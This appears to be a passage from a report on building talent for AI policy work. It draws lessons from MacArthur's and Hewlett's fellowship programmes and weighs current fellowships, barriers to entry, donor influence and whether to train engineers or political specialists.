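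AI funders could easily test whether a fellowship changes people's careers. They could keep the names of applicants who only just missed a place and compare their jobs with the fellows' jobs five years later. The two groups would have been about equally promising when they applied, so a large difference would probably be due to the fellowship.

### Fellowships for nuclear policy

An older programme funded people more than institutions. In the early 1980s the MacArthur Foundation worried that young Americans, disillusioned by the Vietnam War, were staying out of international security. Benedict, Platz and Schlater write in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* that Jerome Wiesner, a former president of MIT who sat on the foundation's board, hoped graduate students would ask established scholars "rude questions". The largest grant in the first round, $6.24 million,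 went to the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American body that supports academic research. Physics Today's *MacArthur doubles the money for research on arms control* reported in 1985 that the grant would pay for 34 fellowships a year for five years.

That is about $37,000 a fellowship, or very roughly $110,000 in today's money, so one grant the size of Hewlett's $15 million ones could support more than 130 people. But 32 of the 34 fellowships each year were for people who were doing a doctorate or had just finished one, and only two were for people in mid-career. The foundation also gave hardly anything to campaign groups in that round, partly because there were so many of them. AI safety funders have made similar choices, and one result is the imbalance between researchers and advocates described earlier.

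The MacArthur Foundation's best-known claim of success is the programme through which the United States paid to dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Benedict and colleagues say the foundation funded several of the scholars who developed the idea, as well as a meeting "around 1992" where experts discussed it with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. But Congress had already passed the senators' bill in late 1991, so the meeting either took place earlier or came too late to inspire the law. Kennette Benedict used to run the foundation's security programme and was talking to its current staff, so this is a friendly account. The case still fits what Dafoe meant when he said most of the value of governance research lies in the people, because the scholars had spent years on the subject before anyone knew that the Soviet Union would collapse.

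MacArthur later left the nuclear field. According to the MacArthur Foundation, evaluators of its last round of grants judged that it had made "mixed progress" in bringing in new people and organisations. "Mixed" was the second-best mark on their four-point scale. After almost four decades of grants, the field evidently still needed newcomers.

The Scoville Fellowship, a smaller scheme, places recent graduates with peace and security groups in Washington. It is named after Herbert Scoville, who advised the Western scientists at Geneva in 1958. The fellowship has awarded 222 places, and host organisations have hired many of the fellows afterwards. But it also reports that many of the 41 groups where fellows worked have since closed or given up their Washington offices, which a fellowship can't prevent.

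### Routes into AI policy in late 2026

Schemes that place political scientists in Congress long predate concern about AI. The American Political Science Association's roster of congressional fellows, APSA (2026), begins in 1953, and its early classes included journalists and federal officials as well as academics. Dick Cheney came to Washington as a fellow in 1968, while he was a doctoral student in politics, and never finished the doctorate. Most newer schemes recruit people for their technical or scientific knowledge.

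| Scheme | Whom it recruits | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| APSA Congressional Fellowship | Political scientists, journalists and others | Congress, for most of a year |
| AAAS fellowships, run by a large American science society | People with doctorates, including social scientists | Congress for a year, or an agency for up to two |
| TechCongress | Engineers and other technologists | Congress, for about a year |
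| Horizon Fellowship | People with knowledge of AI, biotechnology or related subjects | Congress, agencies and think tanks, for up to two years |
| Presidential Management Fellowship | People finishing graduate degrees in any subject | Agencies, for two years, until President Trump ended it in 2025 |

The end of the Presidential Management Fellowship matters most to people with politics or history degrees. The fellowship had brought new graduates of every discipline into federal agencies since 1977, and many stayed. None of the other schemes in the table fully replaces it, because they are small and most are temporary placements with no permanent post at the end.

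Research fellowships are easier to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work. Its author guesses that the number of people who finish them each year is in the mid-hundreds, compared with 2,000–2,500 for technical research. Many last only a few months, and fellows typically write a paper under a supervisor. They suit a political scientist who wants to find out whether AI is interesting, but a fellow who spends the whole time writing will learn little about how a committee works.

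Governance fellowships produce many graduates for such a small field. McAleese's 2025 count found fewer than 500 people worldwide doing non-technical work on AI safety. If 500 people finish a fellowship this year, the organisations in that count would have to double in size to hire them all. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 890 policy jobs in three years, or about 300 a year, and many required more experience. The mismatch is smaller than these figures suggest, because governments and companies outside these counts also hire, and some people take two fellowships. Still, it is uncomfortably similar to what happened in cyber policy, where courses grew faster than jobs.

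A few of the fellowships nevertheless accepted fewer people than they had room for. The review suggests they may not have found enough applicants who met the basic requirements. A field can have more people who can write a research paper than it needs and still have too few who have worked for a senator.

An AI policy group could also recruit some of the experienced Republican staff now leaving congressional committees, and encourage people it has trained to apply for new posts in Congress. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, and the majority party in the House usually gets about two-thirds of each committee's staff budget, so Democratic chairs are hiring while many Republican committee staff need new jobs. Each newly elected House member can also hire up to 18 permanent staff. This opportunity arises at most once every two years, and a fellowship that starts each September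 will miss it.

University posts take the longest to arrange and last the longest. They suit scholars who want to train others or spend years on one problem, such as verification. Mid-career hiring is quicker, because someone who has spent fifteen years in Congress or a foreign ministry can be useful as soon as they know the basics of AI. But few programmes are designed for these people, who can rarely take a three-month fellowship in another city with no job at the end.

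### What keeps people out

Many government jobs are closed to foreigners. American security clearances are for citizens only, with rare exceptions, and can take many months. Paid jobs in Congress go mostly to citizens and some permanent residents. Citizens who may want such work would do well to apply early and keep another job while they wait. Noncitizens can work for a think tank or a different government. Britain, for example, lets Commonwealth citizens with the right to work there apply for most civil service jobs, so a Nigerian or Indian political scientist may find it easier to work for the British government than the American one.

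Most countries have to train their own people, and in a small foreign ministry one official may cover AI, cybersecurity and telecommunications. That official can't leave work for a two-year degree. DiploFoundation, which Malta and Switzerland set up to train diplomats from small and developing countries, teaches mostly online while its students keep their jobs. This would be a sensible model for teaching AI policy. Hewlett at first funded only American institutions, and by 2016 its grantees were complaining that they had too few contacts abroad.

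Party loyalty is another obstacle. In May 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to ask most job applicants how they would advance the president's orders and priorities, though applicants could leave the question blank. Most political offices openly prefer people from their own side, so a training programme whose graduates all belong to one party loses much of its value whenever the other party wins. Just after the 2016 election, when Republicans had won the White House and Congress, the Hewlett Foundation's evaluators found that Republicans saw the foundation's experts as left-leaning. A respected MIT paper on encryption had, in one interviewee's words, "barely penetrated into the conservative side". The foundation later ran a programme for young professionals with the libertarian Charles Koch Institute. An AI fellowship could similarly ask a conservative organisation to choose half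 of each class and a progressive one to choose the other half.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that people who work on American policy usually have to live in or near Washington, and those who work on EU policy in Brussels. The obstacle is mainly financial, so a programme can help by paying for the move and a few months' rent. It could also place people in state capitals, where legislators are passing most American AI laws and one knowledgeable staffer may make more difference.

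Scholars have a different problem, since a year in government can leave a gap in their publications when they come up for tenure. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 partly solves this by letting a US federal agency borrow someone from a university for up to two years, usually with an extension available, while they keep their university post. A funder could go further by paying a department to create a permanent job in AI politics, on condition that its tenure committee counts a report to a regulator or a stint in Congress toward tenure. The department would probably agree more readily if the funder paid for the first five years.

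Good supervision is also scarce. The 2026 review describes a shortage of mentors for technical research, but governance seems to be short of them too. If 500 fellows a year each needed an experienced supervisor, and each supervisor could take four, the field would need 125 supervisors. Green-Lowe counted about 56 full-time advocates in the United States in 2025, and most of them had other work to do. Retired staffers and diplomats could help one day a week. A funder could also pay for one mid-career hire for every few juniors, instead of the one in seventeen that MacArthur chose in 1985.

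Some people never apply because the field seems closed to outsiders. In an article on the AI safety movement's culture, Transformer cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, whose main complaints about their own community included that it was too insular and argued too theoretically. The article also notes that women worry about AI much more than men do but hold few of the jobs. Newcomers often find work through friends, and employers want people who already share the movement's concerns, because fellows who don't may be less likely to stay. But this preference excludes many people who know how to win votes in Congress, since most of them haven't read the movement's writing on superintelligence.

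Anton Leicht gave Transformer the opposite view. He worries that a movement which tries to speak for everyone will drop its concern with catastrophic risk, and that outsiders will damage its reputation for expertise. John Sherman's brief time at the Center for AI Safety seems to support him. The center hired Sherman, who had worked for decades in television and video, to run its public engagement. It parted with him about two weeks later over clips in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. But the clips came from podcasts that an employer could have found before hiring him, so the lesson may just be to check candidates more carefully.

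Closed groups can be useful too. Seven people told Hewlett's evaluators in 2016 that one of their best sources of advice was the Cyber Loop, an online group that admitted people only on a member's recommendation. It worked because members trusted each other and because they came from companies, campaign groups, the hacker community and the White House. An AI employer could copy this by being strict about honesty and skill but much less so about background. For a lobbying job, it could ask candidates to brief a sceptical former staffer for ten minutes, which would test the skills the job requires better than asking for their views on AI timelines.

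### Fellows on a donor's payroll

Various critics worry about the use of private money to train people for government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working in congressional offices and federal agencies that dealt with AI, with salaries paid largely by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention towards distant catastrophes and licensing rules that might suit the biggest AI companies. Two months later Politico reported that several of those companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, were helping to pay for AAAS fellows who worked on AI in the Senate.

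The organisations replied that their donors had no say in choosing or placing the fellows. That answers the concern that donors directly pick who advises senators, and a senator can always ignore a fellow's advice. But donors can also have influence through the kinds of expertise they fund. If one donor pays for ten people who know about biological weapons and nobody pays for an expert on labour law, Senate offices will have better advice on biological weapons than on labour law. Fellows may also hope for a later job at an organisation that the same donor funds, and choose their words accordingly.

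The better reply is that without fellows, Congress would still have to get advice from somewhere. Most AI lobbyists work for companies, and an overworked staffer with no fellow to ask will probably ask one of them. A few of Hewlett's interviewees had the opposite fear, that the agency would win fellows over and they would stop thinking independently. Their fear suggests that fellows' loyalty often shifts from a distant donor to the people they work with.

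Some precautions are easy to take. Offices could publish who pays each fellow, and keep fellows from working on bills that directly affect the donor's business. Fellowship schemes could pool money from donors who disagree with each other, so that no single donor has much influence. The cleanest solution would be for Congress to fund more expert staff itself, but members are reluctant to vote to increase their own offices' budgets.

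### A government that wants engineers

American agencies have recently shown more interest in people who can build software than in people who understand institutions. In December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to recruit about 1,000 engineers, data scientists and AI specialists for two-year terms in federal agencies starting in 2026. Large technology companies agreed to consider the recruits for jobs afterwards and to lend managers to the programme. No scheme of similar size has replaced the Presidential Management Fellowship for graduates in politics or public administration.

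Engineers were arriving as many other officials left. The head of the government's personnel office said in late 2025 that about 317,000 people had left federal service that year and 68,000 had joined. Early in the year, agencies had dismissed thousands of recent hires, including AI specialists whom the Biden administration had just recruited, and had shut 18F, a respected team that helped agencies buy and build software. Critics argue that the state is losing its ability to carry out policy at all. The number of departures can't settle that, because it doesn't show which skills were lost, and some offices may well have been too large. But new engineers depend on colleagues who know how to write a rule that survives in court or get money released on time, and training those colleagues takes much longer than two years.

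Political specialists will therefore probably have better prospects in Congress, the states and outside organisations than in a federal agency until at least 2029. The Tech Force may also create openings for them, because its thousand engineers on short contracts will need someone to explain when the law rules out an obvious solution.

### Whom to teach what

An organisation that needs knowledge of both AI and politics can teach AI to political specialists, teach politics to engineers, or hire some of each and have them work together.

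| Approach | Speed | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach AI to political specialists | Weeks for the basics | A short course, and an engineer to call | They can't tell when a company's engineer is misleading them |
| Teach politics to engineers | A year or two in a placement | A salary that competes with AI companies | They dismiss political objections, or leave for industry |
| Build mixed teams | As long as it takes to hire | At least two salaries, and a manager who understands both | Each half does its own work and never checks the other's |

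Nearly all of Hewlett's interviewees in 2016 favoured teaching politics to engineers. "You can teach policy quicker than you can teach coding", one political insider told the evaluators. That is probably true of facts, such as which committee handles which bill, but much less convincing for judgement and trust, which the employers MATS interviewed thought nobody could get from reading alone. A placement in government can teach both, but some of Hewlett's interviewees thought it had to last at least 18 months to be most useful. Most political jobs in AI also need far less technical knowledge than designing a secure network does.

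The Council on Foreign Relations' *To Build a More Capable Cyber Policy Field, Teach Policy to Technologists* supports the same approach but makes it sound harder. It argues that technologists often assume past policies failed for lack of technical knowledge, propose ideas that someone else has probably proposed already, and reject solutions because they distrust government. It advises them to take a degree in public policy, spend a year on a fellowship or get a job in government, any of which would largely mean changing careers.

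Some engineers do policy work very well. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford computer scientist, spent 18 months at the Federal Communications Commission with Hewlett's support and told the evaluators that the work had more impact than anything before it. In 2024 the Justice Department made Mayer its first chief AI officer. But Mayer also had a law degree, so the example shows what an unusually well-prepared person can do. Programmes for engineers also need political specialists to teach them. Social scientists did much of the teaching in Georgia Tech's security policy fellowship for scientists and engineers, which the MacArthur Foundation supported with $1.3 million.

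Suppose a safety group wants someone to brief Senate offices on testing rules, and can pay $150,000 a year. Placing an engineer in government for 18 months first would cost $225,000, and the engineer might then take a better offer. A former Senate staffer at the same salary could start at once, and six weeks of AI training would cost about $17,000 in pay. The staffer is the better choice for a group that needs results before the next Congress. A foundation planning for the next thirty years might still prefer to train the engineer, since very few people can both examine a model and negotiate over the law that governs it.

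An employer that builds a mixed team doesn't have to choose between technical and policy experts, but this works only if the team's members change each other's work. After Hewlett had spent $163.6 million over ten years, the people it funded still described the two groups as divided. Before making offers, an employer could test whether candidates will work together by giving an engineer and a former staffer two hours to improve a draft bill. If the engineer fixes the definition of a model, the staffer fixes the list of agencies and neither asks the other a question, they probably won't ask once they're hired.
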